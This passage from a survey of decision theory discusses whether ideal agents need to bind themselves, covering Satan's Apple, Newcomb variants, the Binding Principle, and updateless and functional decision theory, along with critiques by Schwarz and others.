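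Mintoff's reply to the dilemma depends on this account of intention, which owes much to the philosopher Michael Bratman. An intention is stable, so by default it persists without being reconsidered, though relevant new information can lead the agent to revise it. A commitment can therefore be revocable without being reviewed at every moment. The neighbour has helped and the crops are in, as the farmer expected, and he has learned nothing that would give him cause to think again. If he does what he intended, he acts freely, and Mintoff argues that he can act rationally too. Mintoff's own example is a man who accepts $30 in advance to mow a lawn for ten weeks. Few people would call him irrational for then mowing it.

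The reply is convincing for people, who would exhaust themselves if they reconsidered every plan, and who often reconsider badly. It is weaker for an idealised agent. As van Hees and Roy note, decision theorists usually assume that deliberation takes such an agent no time or effort. The agent would lose nothing by reconsidering, and if it did, it would see that it could keep the $30 and leave the grass uncut. A defender of Mintoff would have to explain why it should not reconsider.

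MacIntosh himself thought that rational agents would keep these commitments, but only after changing what they want. He argued that when a commitment would serve an agent's present aims, it is rational for the agent to revise those aims so that keeping the commitment serves the new ones. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent should come to care more about keeping its promises than about its original goals, and the nation should come to prefer retaliating. Each then maximises expected utility both when it changes its preferences and when it acts on the new ones.

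This is close to the self-corruption that Kavka described, except that MacIntosh saw nothing irrational in it. Changing the agent's preferences removes the conflict between the commitment and expected utility, because the altered agent prefers to keep the commitment. But an idealised agent whose preferences are stable by definition can't do this. If the hitchhiker learns on the drive into town to value honesty above $1,000, it will pay gladly, but if it still wants only the money, MacIntosh's theory gives it no reason to pay.

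## Whether ideal agents need the power to bind themselves, 2004 to 2010

Parfit's hitchhiker and Gauthier's farmer do badly because someone else can foresee what they will do. In 2004 three philosophers described an idealised agent that brings disaster on itself by making one good choice after another, even though nobody predicts what it will do. It would have avoided the disaster if it had been able to bind itself. Philosophers have since disagreed over whether to blame the agent's theory of choice or only its situation.

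### Satan's Apple

The case comes from *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003), which *Mind* published in 2004. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she must leave the Garden of Eden. She wants above all to stay, and then to eat as much apple as possible.

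Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigned numbers to the story. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the second is half of the remainder and worth 1/4, and so on, so that the whole apple is worth 1. Leaving Eden is worth −10 to her. Satan offers the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later and the third 15 seconds after that, and he has offered them all by the end of the second minute.

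Suppose Eve's choice about one piece neither affects her other choices nor gives her evidence about them. Let v be the value of all the other pieces she takes. Piece n is worth 1/2ⁿ.

| | She takes finitely many other pieces | She takes infinitely many other pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Takes piece n | v + 1/2ⁿ | v + 1/2ⁿ − 10 |
| Refuses piece n | v | v − 10 |

Taking the piece is better by 1/2ⁿ in both columns, so Eve takes it. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and ends with 1 − 10 = −9. Refusing everything would have given her 0, and stopping after ten pieces about 0.999. She can foresee this from the start. A lone agent with a finite series of choices avoids such trouble by working backwards from its last choice, but Eve can't do this because her series has no last choice.

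If Eve had to choose all her pieces at once, she could easily avoid disaster. Satan might argue that since each piece is worth taking, she must choose a selection that includes them all. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that this inference holds only in finite cases. If someone has finitely many outfits and a pair of green trousers improves every one, the best outfit must include the trousers. Eve has no best selection, because any finite number of pieces would be better with one more. She can only pick some large number, such as a million, which would give her almost the whole apple.

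Binding would let Eve make the same choice when the pieces come one by one. She could commit at the start to taking the first million pieces and no others. A plan she could revise would not help, because after the millionth piece the next one would still be worth taking. The binding must also be perfect. Arntzenius and colleagues credit the philosopher Jamie Dreier with the point that if she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independent of the others, she would be practically certain to take infinitely many.

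They found the same pattern in a series of bets on a coin that someone tosses until it lands tails.

| | First tails on toss 1 | First tails on toss 2 | First tails on toss 3 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | |
| Bet 1 | +$3 | – | – | $1.50 |
| Bet 2 | −$4 | +$9 | – | $0.25 |
| Bet 3 | – | −$10 | +$21 | $0.125 |
| Bet 4 (also +$45 on toss 4) | – | – | −$22 | $0.0625 |
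| All bets in the endless series | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

Bet 1 also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. Every bet is favourable, but a gambler who accepts them all loses $1 however the coin falls. If he bound himself to stop after ten bets, he would have an expected gain of almost $2.

### Single decisions and whole sequences

Arntzenius and colleagues accept that when Eve's choices don't influence one another, rationality requires her to take every piece. To make this easier to believe, they replace her with an infinite line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece and caring only about her interests. Adviser 37 can't affect the others, and whatever they do, Eve is better off with piece 37. So he recommends taking it, and the others do the same for their pieces. Eve is expelled as a result, even though no adviser has made a mistake.

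An evidential decision theorist might disagree about adviser 37. If adviser 37 thinks the others reason as he does, refusing his piece would be good evidence that they are refusing theirs. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, don't count this as a reason to refuse. Meacham's version avoids the dispute by making Eve's choices evidentially as well as causally independent, so both theories lead her to the same outcome.

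Arntzenius and colleagues reject the view that each of Eve's choices was rational but the sequence as a whole was not. They argue that people only ever face particular decisions at particular times, and that a norm for whole sequences would give them no motive in any of those decisions. They also don't think an agent is less rational because it can't bind itself. An agent that has this power should use it, they argue, while one that lacks it will be exploited in some situations through no fault in its reasoning.

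Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives a fuller argument for judging single decisions. He holds that a rational "ought" should guide agents, so it can apply only to what they can do and believe to be fully under their control. If a hiker could ford a swollen creek but seriously doubts that she can, it would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. Hedden concludes that an agent's options are just the decisions it can make at that moment. It can decide now to carry out a series of acts, and that decision may be rational or irrational, but the series itself is not an option because the later acts depend on later decisions.

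Hedden applies this to Parfit's Russian nobleman. At 20 the nobleman is a fervent leftist, but he knows he will be a fervent rightist by middle age. He will inherit $100,000 at 60. He can sign a contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing ones. Each donation seems best to him when he makes it, whatever he does at the other age. But the two cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both. Hedden compares the young and old man to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, who can both defect without either being irrational. If the young man believes he can bind his older self and fails to, he has made a bad decision. If he believes he can't, he may sign the contract and later make the opposing gift without ever deciding irrationally.

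Anyone who holds this view has to explain why some sequences of choices look foolish. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, imagines someone who pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple and then another nickel to swap back. He suggests that people have a standing desire to tell flattering but believable stories about themselves, so at the second trade they have a reason not to look fickle.

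Doody supports this with two game-show examples. In one, a contestant puts a $50 voucher in the box that holds a beach holiday, then changes her mind and takes the box with the skiing trip. In the other, the contestant doesn't know which box holds the holiday she wants, so she puts the voucher in the one that has a five-in-six chance of holding it. The holiday turns out to be in the other box, and she takes that one. Both contestants lose the voucher, but only the first seems irrational. According to Doody, this is because she could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach holiday, whereas the second contestant had no way to hide her bad luck.

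An idealised agent that cares only about money has no such story to protect. Doody thinks we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about agents like that. If he is right, the feeling that Eve must have gone wrong is weak evidence that she did. But Hedden's account faces the difficulty that it requires agents to know which decisions they can make, and someone facing Kavka's toxin puzzle might wrongly believe that they could decide to drink.

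### The Binding Principle and "why ain'cha rich?"

Meacham generalized the verdict on Eve into what he called the Binding Principle. It holds that a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. Arntzenius and colleagues had not put it this way, but they confirmed to Meacham that it was their position.

Meacham defines the ability to bind oneself as having extra acts available. For every policy the agent might follow, one of its acts leads directly to the outcome the policy would have produced. He contrasts this with strong willpower, which an agent has if it always does what it planned. Willpower would not help an agent that always follows standard decision theory, because such an agent can't carry out a plan that requires it to depart from the theory later.

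The principle affects a well-known argument for evidential decision theory. Everyone can see in advance that in Newcomb's problem one-boxers usually leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper summed up the challenge to causal decision theorists as "if you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" The usual answer is that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality. Meacham thought this answer was consistent but unlikely to persuade an evidential decision theorist, who thinks an act is rational if a predictor reliably rewards it in advance.

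Defenders of causal decision theory therefore looked for cases in which evidential decision theorists end up poor too. Gibbard and Harper pointed to the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, in which the agent can see what is in both boxes before she chooses. She learns nothing about the contents from her choice, so both theories recommend taking both boxes, and followers of either theory usually get only $1,000.

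Arntzenius supplied another case in 2008. The Yankees and the Red Sox will play ten games, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each one. The agent bets on every game at these odds:

| | Yankees win | Red Sox win |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1 | −$2 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | −$1 | +$2 |

A bet on the Yankees is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = $0.70 on average, and a bet on the Red Sox is worth −$0.70. But before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win or lose. A causal decision theorist ignores the prediction, because it has no effect on the game, and bets on the Yankees. An evidential decision theorist always bets on the Red Sox. If she hears that she will win, she would rather win $2 on the Red Sox than $1 on the Yankees, and if she hears that she will lose, she would rather lose $1 on the Red Sox than $2 on the Yankees. After ten games the causal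 decision theorist can expect to be up $7 and the evidential decision theorist down $7. Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, object that the example is subtly incoherent.

Someone who accepts the Binding Principle can dismiss both cases without deciding whether they are coherent. An evidential decision theorist who can bind herself will commit to the Yankees before the predictor speaks, and to taking one box before she sees the boxes. Causal decision theorists can't escape the original argument this way. Meacham imagines a predictor who fills the boxes before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can then affect the prediction, so a causal decision theorist has no reason to bind himself to taking one box. The table shows the usual results, with the predictor acting before the agent's birth in both versions of Newcomb's problem.

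| | Evidential, unable to bind | Evidential, able to bind | Causal, able to bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Transparent boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Baseball bets | −$7 | +$7 | +$7 |

So evidential decision theory would have the better record under the principle. But Schwarz argues in *Why ain'cha rich?* that comparing records is fair only between agents who face the same choice. He imagines a dinner host who gives causal decision theorists a five-star menu and offers evidential decision theorists rotten rat meat or stale bread. The causal decision theorists eat better, but this isn't evidence of which group chooses better.

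It is hard to decide which agents face the same choice. Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, compares agents who have the same information when they choose, and by that standard one-boxers do better. Schwarz compares agents for whom everything outside their control is the same, including the contents of the opaque box, so two-boxers always finish $1,000 ahead. He admits that neither can defend his standard without assuming his conclusion. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow develops a causal theory on which the sign of rationality is the wealth that agents create in the long run, not the wealth they end up with.

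Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, shows how arbitrary the comparisons can be. A player sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who has not seen the coin, but has reliably predicted the player's policy, then guesses how it landed. The player receives:

| | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
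| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, an evidential decision theorist says "Down", since the demon will have foreseen this and will guess tails, which pays 44. Her announcements therefore reveal how the coin landed, and she averages (40 + 44) / 2 = 42. A follower of one of Gallow's causal theories says "Up" both times, so the demon has to guess at random and the player averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28) / 4 = 127. If the 400 prize were less than 60, the evidential decision theorist would do better. That prize is available only after heads, and the theories disagree only about what to do after tails. Under the Binding Principle, her lower average would not count against evidential decision theory here either, since an evidential decision theorist who could bind herself before the toss would commit to saying "Up".

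### The comparison with randomised acts

Meacham described what the Binding Principle would achieve in order to argue against it. He compared it with a defence of causal decision theory in a case called Death in Damascus. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he expects to meet the man, based on a highly reliable prediction, and the man will die if he goes to that city. A causal decision theorist can't settle on either city. If he decides on Aleppo, he has evidence that Death will be there, so Damascus looks better. If he then switches to Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason.

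The man could escape this by letting a coin decide. If Death can't predict the toss, he has a 50% chance of survival. A defender of causal decision theory might say that the instability doesn't count against the theory, because it arises only for agents who can't randomise. Meacham finds this implausible. The coin gives the man a new option and much better prospects, so he now faces a different problem. We can still ask what he should do without the coin, and a bad answer to that question counts against a theory.

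Adding binding acts also changes the problem. Meacham discusses Reed Richter's version of the Damascus case, in which the man starts in the desert, an hour from each city, with five hours left until jackals come out to eat him. He walks towards one city until he grows more confident that Death is waiting there, then turns back towards the other, and wastes four hours this way. He would not dither if he could bind himself to keep walking, but Meacham argues that this only shows he would be fine in a different situation. The power to bind himself would be useful, but so would omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory's bad advice to agents who aren't omniscient.

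Meacham does accept a weaker principle. If an agent that can't bind itself would get a bad result under every decision theory, that result is not a fault in any particular theory. He argues that this doesn't excuse standard decision theory, because other theories can keep Eve in the Garden.

Meacham's argument is convincing against anyone who admits that Eve's expulsion looks bad for standard decision theory but explains it away by her inability to bind herself. Arntzenius and colleagues can deny that it looks bad, because they think each adviser is right about his own piece and a bad joint result doesn't show that any of them was wrong. Parfit could give Gauthier the same reply about useful dispositions that lead to acts that leave the agent worse off. Meacham counts the expulsion as one mark against standard decision theory but allows that the theory may still be the best overall. Without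 the Binding Principle, the transparent boxes and the baseball bets again count against evidential decision theory, so the question about riches no longer favours it over causal decision theory.

### Acting as one would have bound oneself to act

To show that a theory could avoid these losses without binding, Meacham constructed one. It scores each policy s by its cohesive expected utility:

CoEU(s) = Σ ic(w : s) × iu(w), summed over the possible ways w that the world might be.

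Here iu(w) is the utility that the agent initially assigned to w, and ic(w : s) is its initial degree of belief in w on the supposition that it follows policy s. The theory has an evidential and a causal version, depending on how this supposition is understood. The agent finds the policy with the highest score and performs the act that this policy assigns to its present situation, which is the act it would have bound itself to perform at the outset. Unlike McClennen's and Gauthier's theories, this one doesn't require the agent to have special willpower or to have made an earlier plan.

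The transparent boxes show how this differs from ordinary maximising. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential version assigns $990,000 to the policy of always taking only the large box and $11,000 to the policy of always taking both. These are the values that evidential decision theory assigns to the two acts in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. An agent that follows the theory therefore takes only the large box even when it can see that both are full, although taking both then has an expected utility $1,000 higher.

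In Satan's Apple, taking exactly the first million pieces scores almost 1, and taking them all scores −9. No policy is best, so Meacham lets the agent follow any policy whose score is close enough to the upper limit. Eve may stop after a million pieces, but she may also continue, because at every point some acceptable policy includes the next piece. Meacham notes that the theory permits her to avoid disaster but does not require it. McClennen's and Gauthier's theories would require her to stop at a certain piece if she had planned to stop there.

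An obvious objection is that an agent should act on what it believes now, not on what it believed at first. Meacham replies that the theory takes account of new evidence, since a policy can assign different acts to agents who have learned different things, though what an agent learns doesn't change how the policies are ranked. He adds that the objector begs the question by simply assuming, if they do, that a reasonable act maximises expected utility on present beliefs. That is fair, but it gives no reason to rank policies by initial beliefs. Meacham's reason for doing so is that the theory gives intuitively correct verdicts in cases like Eve's. He prefers to treat an agent's initial beliefs as the degrees of belief it ought to have with no evidence, because using the ones it happened to have first would be arbitrary.

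He admits that the theory has counterintuitive results of its own, and gives the transparent boxes as one example. Another concerns an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Suppose going and staying sober is worth 10 to her, staying at home is worth 5, and going and drinking is worth −20. If she has a 90% chance of drinking if she goes, going has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20) = −17, so she should stay at home. But the policy of going and not drinking scores 10, because the formula gives the utility she would get if she followed the policy. Under the theory, she should therefore go to the bar, where she will probably drink.

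This is a serious fault in advice for people. It matters less for an idealised agent, which has stable preferences and no reason to expect such a lapse. But that agent would still leave the visible $1,000 behind.

### What a bound agent does

The comparison between binding and randomising can also support the view that ideal agents need both abilities. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz recalls arguing earlier that ideal agents must be able to randomise, a claim Meacham thought clearly false. Schwarz is also somewhat sympathetic to the idea that they must be able to bind themselves. He attributes this idea to Arntzenius and colleagues, but they had said only that the ability is useful and that lacking it is no defect.

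Even an agent that can bind itself should not always do so. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes a game with two boxes. The opaque box holds $100 if an infallible predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. The agent can take the opaque box, take both, or let a coin toss decide, and the predictor can't foresee how the coin will land. Before opening the box, the agent bets on whether the prediction was correct. A bet that it was correct wins $25 if right and loses $75 if wrong, while a bet that it was incorrect wins $75 if right and loses $25 if wrong.

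| Plan | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "correct" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "correct" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |
| Coin, bet "correct" | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
| Coin, bet "wrong" | $125 on average | $25 on average |

An agent that makes the two choices separately can take one box, then bet that the prediction was correct, and collect $125. If it makes both at once, it can't rationally stay with that plan, because if the predictor foresaw one box, taking both and betting "wrong" would pay $175. But if the agent made that switch, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the agent would lose $25. On the form of causal decision theory that Schwarz considers, the agent can settle only on tossing the coin and betting "wrong". The opaque box is then equally likely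 to be full or empty, and the plan is worth $75, so the agent does better by leaving its later bet open.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, binding does help an agent that knows about the problem before the prediction. Schwarz accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that an ideal agent would then bind itself to take one box, and would take only one when the boxes appeared. But he denies that it would decide to take one box, because binding turns its later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without weighing its information or goals. On this view, a rational agent can end up taking one box even though it could never rationally decide to.

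When a hitchhiker binds himself in the desert to pay the driver $1,000, his later payment is not an exception to maximising expected utility, because his only decision was to bind himself, and that decision maximised it. By contrast, an agent that follows Meacham's theory and sees that both boxes are full is still free to take both, but it takes only one, which has the lower expected utility.

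## One-boxing and acting as if one had committed, from 2009 to 2026

Causal and evidential decision theorists agree that an agent that hears about Newcomb's problem before the prediction should commit itself to one-boxing if it can. The predictor needn't be very good for this to pay. Let p be the probability that it predicts correctly, whichever way the agent chooses. In dollars, a policy of one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p. A policy of taking both boxes is worth 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p, which comes to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. One-boxing is worth more when

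2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 50.05%.

If the predictor is right 51% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $510,000 and taking both boxes $491,000. One-boxing would therefore have the higher expected value even if the predictor were a person who guesses other people's choices only slightly better than a coin toss.

In the transparent version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the million. So the agent should bind itself to leave the $1,000 in that case, and to take both boxes if the large one is empty. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, this is worth

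0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

An agent that decides on the spot takes both boxes whatever it sees, which is worth only $11,000.

Causal and evidential decision theorists both decide this way once they can see the money, though both would have bound themselves beforehand if they could. Since 2009 a number of writers, many of them outside academic philosophy, have disagreed with both, arguing that an agent that never had the chance to bind itself should act as if it had. The idea comes naturally to newcomers. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, the one-boxers argued that committing to one box would make the million likely, and few of them reasoned like evidential decision theorists. After some discussion, many agreed that their argument also supports leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are transparent.

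### Updateless choice

The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed an influential version of this idea on LessWrong in 2009. An ordinary agent that sees the million rules out the possibility that the box is empty, then picks the best act given that the money is there. An updateless agent instead uses the beliefs it had before it received its present evidence. It calculates the expected utility of each policy under those earlier beliefs, allowing for what others would do if they predicted that policy. It then performs the act that the best policy assigns to its present situation.

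In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem there are two things the agent might see and two things it can do in each case, which gives four policies. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, they are worth:

| Policy | If the large box is full | If it is empty | Value before the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 only on seeing the million | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
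| Always leave the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Never leave the $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Leave the $1,000 only if the large box is empty | $1,001,000 | $0 | $10,010 |

An updateless agent that sees the million follows the policy in the top row and takes only the large box. It believes what it sees, but it uses the observation to identify its situation, not to rank the policies. Meacham's cohesive decision theory, published a year later, works in much the same way.

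This agent leaves with a million dollars, but in a case known as counterfactual mugging, the updateless agent pays and gets nothing. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives $10,000 to any agent that it expects would have handed over $100 on tails. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so the updateless agent pays when the coin lands tails. Any agent that cares only about money would have bound itself to pay if it had known of the game in advance. But once the coin has landed tails, an agent that refuses ends up $100 richer than one that pays.

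The case becomes harder if a mathematical fact replaces the coin. Commenters on the LessWrong post *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* discuss a version that depends on whether the twentieth digit of pi is even, which neither the agent nor the predictor knows at first. One of them quotes the researcher Martín Soto's explanation of the difficulty. To find out what an agent would do if a coin had landed the other way, a predictor can simulate the agent and give it a false report of the toss. The simulated agent cannot tell that this report is false, but it could detect a false report about a digit of pi by calculating the digit. An updateless agent therefore has to decide how many of its own deductions to ignore.

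### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, reached similar verdicts by different reasoning. They start with two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both are adding 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a choice and an accurate prediction of it are related in the same way, because the agent and the predictor both work out what the agent's decision procedure yields in that situation. They call this relation subjunctive dependence and distinguish it from mere correlation, such as both calculators happening to be pink, since repainting one would not change the other.

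An agent that follows functional decision theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. For each act open to it, it supposes that the function yields that act. It then changes everything that depends on the output, including other people's predictions and the choices of any exact copies of itself, and holds everything else fixed. Finally, it takes the act with the best expected result. The difference from causal decision theory shows in the quantity that each tells the agent to maximise:

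Causal: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

Functional: E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

V is the utility of the outcome, x is what the agent has observed, P is the agent's beliefs and G is its map of what depends on what. The operator "do" sets one variable and recalculates only those that depend on it. A causal decision theorist sets its physical act, which leaves the prediction unchanged. A follower of functional decision theory sets the output of its decision function, which changes the prediction too. In the first formula x rules out possibilities, while in the second it only identifies which of the function's outputs the agent is setting.

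In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, functional decision theory gives the same expected utilities as evidential decision theory, so the agent takes one box. The two theories differ in the smoking lesion problem, where smoking is harmless but a lesion makes people fond of smoking and also gives them cancer. An evidential decision theorist doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. A follower of functional decision theory smokes, because the lesion does not depend on anyone's decision function.

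Yudkowsky and Soares use precommitment to show that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion problem. Suppose a causal decision theorist is offered two binding commitments: to take one box, before the prediction is made, and to give up smoking, before the cancer spreads. She would accept the first because it brings her the million, and refuse the second because it does nothing for her health. They admit that the smoking case is badly confused, since it requires agents who don't know their own desires, and suggest that philosophers drop it.

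| | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Transparent boxes, seeing the million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Two boxes | Smoke | Two boxes |
| Evidential | One box | Don't smoke | Two boxes |
| Functional | One box | Smoke | One box |

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy* and argued that it avoids counterexamples to both older theories.

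Agents that follow functional decision theory make exceptions to maximising expected utility in some cases but not others. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, one-boxing has the higher expected utility if the agent uses probabilities conditional on each act. But an agent that can see the million would get more by taking both boxes, so leaving the $1,000 is an exception. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this description, because they hold that their agent always maximises expected utility and that the other theories are mistaken about what would happen if the agent chose differently.

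### Three arguments for leaving the $1,000

Yudkowsky and Soares note that many people would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker case but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. They consider the cases equivalent because in each, an agent gets something worth $1,000,000 only if someone foresees that it will give up $1,000 afterwards. They suspect that people judge the cases differently because paying the driver feels like a moral duty, or because death in the desert is easier to picture than an empty box. They give three arguments for giving up the $1,000 in both cases.

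The argument from precommitment starts from the premise that causal and evidential decision theorists would both bind themselves to leave the $1,000 if they had warning. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to do something, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had. They add that binding is a poor substitute for having the right theory, because it takes foresight and can cost money. The stranded hitchhiker had no reason to post a forfeit before he set out, and he can't arrange one in the desert. An agent that always does what it would have bound itself to do needs no warning or binding device. It also never has reason, by its own theory, to switch theories before the next problem of this kind, whereas a causal decision theorist does.

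Another argument starts from economists' usual assumption that free information cannot leave a rational agent worse off on average, because the agent can ignore it. But an evidential decision theorist would pay to be blindfolded before seeing the transparent boxes. If the blindfold turned the problem back into the ordinary one, it would raise her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. An agent that follows functional decision theory would do equally well without the blindfold. This is an advantage, but it isn't clear that lacking it is a fault. Information is harmless to someone whose choices nobody else is trying to predict. Schelling's kidnapping victim was worse off because he could inform on his captor, and knowledge can likewise leave a person worse off if others foresee how he will use it.

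The argument from utility is that agents who leave the $1,000 end up richer. Yudkowsky and Soares think this point gives the other two arguments their force. They say that anyone, whatever decision theory they held, would be glad to learn that a beloved daughter followed functional decision theory. It would be odd, they add, if parents had to hide the correct theory of rationality from their children. Parfit thought that a useful disposition could lead to irrational acts, so he would have accepted this odd result.

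### From binding oneself to acting as if bound

The argument from precommitment infers that because one has good reason to bind oneself to leave the $1,000, one has reason to leave it even if one never did so. Parfit rejected this kind of inference when Gauthier made it. Binding oneself before the prediction changes what the predictor will do, but leaving the $1,000 afterwards does not, so a good reason to bind oneself is not automatically a reason to leave the money. Similarly, it may have been sensible to insure a house last January, but if the owner forgot and the house did not burn down, she has no reason to send the insurer last year's premium now.

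Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the insurer's treatment of her last year did not depend on what she would do this January, whereas the predictor fills the box because of what the agent will do. They think it is a mistake to imagine the agent taking both boxes while the prediction stays the same, because if the agent's procedure led it to take both boxes, an accurate predictor would already have foreseen that. They compare this mistake to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

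Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post based on his referee's report for a philosophy journal, thinks this gets ordinary conditionals wrong. Suppose an agent can see that the large box is empty. The predictor has made mistakes before, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. Schwarz thinks it is natural to say that if the agent took only that box, it would get nothing. He grants that a reading on which it would get a million may become available when the predictor is very reliable, but he finds the ordinary reading much more salient. He also points out that leaving the $1,000 on seeing the million is supposed to be better partly because it makes seeing the million more likely, but the agent has already seen the million when it chooses.

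Schwarz calls the theory's recommendation in the transparent case "insane" but admits neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. The argument from utility was meant to settle the dispute, but he doubts it can, because the two sides measure success differently. Agents who leave the $1,000 come out ahead only if the comparison counts how often each kind of agent finds the million. Schwarz thinks it can make sense to count this, but says the comparison then answers a different question, namely which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent.

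Schwarz adds that such an engineer could instead build an agent that follows causal decision theory but cares about other people or has a strong sense of pride. That agent would cooperate with its friends and stand up to people who threaten it because it would prefer to. It would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks situations like Newcomb's almost never arise. This defence resembles MacIntosh's proposal about revising one's aims. It shows how to build a successful agent, but not what an existing agent that cares only about money should do.

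The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn tried to justify one-boxing within causal decision theory in his 2011 paper *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*. The usual causal diagram of Newcomb's problem starts with the agent's act, and no arrow leads from the act to the prediction. Spohn used a larger diagram that includes the beliefs, desires and intentions that cause the act, which can also influence the prediction. An agent that reasons with this diagram can ask which state of mind would be best. The best state is one that leads to one-boxing, because it helps bring about the million. Spohn treated the toxin puzzle in the same way, since the agent earns the money by intending to drink. Schwarz reports that Spohn would have everyone bind themselves to one-boxing now, in case they ever meet such a predictor.

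This gives a causal reason to form the intention early. It is less convincing for an agent that first hears of the problem when the boxes are in front of it. If the predictor examined the agent's mind yesterday, an intention formed today cannot influence the prediction. Spohn's agent can be glad if it was already inclined to take one box, but it cannot change its earlier inclination now.

### Supposing that a function had a different output

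Functional decision theory requires the agent to suppose something impossible. If a function yields "one box" in a given situation, that is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent has to ask what the world would be like if the function had yielded "two boxes" instead. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no one has a satisfactory account of such suppositions. They say that working out what depends on a function's output may be the theory's largest open problem. In the theory's defense, they argue that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false, and that people are fairly good at judging how others would predict them.

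Schwarz objects that when mathematicians assume something false, they usually do so to derive a contradiction. From a contradiction anything follows, including that the box is full and that it is empty. He also finds it strange that the agent supposes something about functional decision theory in general, not just about its own dispositions. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. Suppose that life without children is worth 50 to him, life with children 10 and never having existed 0. If the theory recommended childlessness, his father would have had no children either, and he would not exist. So he compares 10 with 0 and becomes a father, although he already exists and could have had 50. Nothing he decides now can affect whether he was born, even if, as a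 defender might say, men whose fathers chose otherwise were never born.

The blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* argues that the theory gives no definite advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent's procedure. Real predictors use some other procedure that usually gives the same answer, and the post argues that there is no fact about what that procedure would yield if the agent's function were different. It compares two predictors that always agree and are right 99.9% of the time. One simulates the agent, and the other checks whether the agent has a gene that correlates with taking both boxes. Each puts $3,000 in the first box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and the second box holds $1,000. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box against the simulator and both against the gene-checker, even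 though swapping one predictor for the other would never change what is in the first box.

Followers of functional decision theory may accept that result, since the same distinction lets them smoke in the lesion case. The post also quotes an objection from the philosopher Will MacAskill that is harder for them to accept. In his example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and vice versa. The two calculators compute the same function if the minus sign means "positive" in that country, and different functions if it means "negative". MacAskill concludes that whether two physical processes run the same algorithm depends on how people interpret them, while the theory needs a fact about this that doesn't depend on interpretation.

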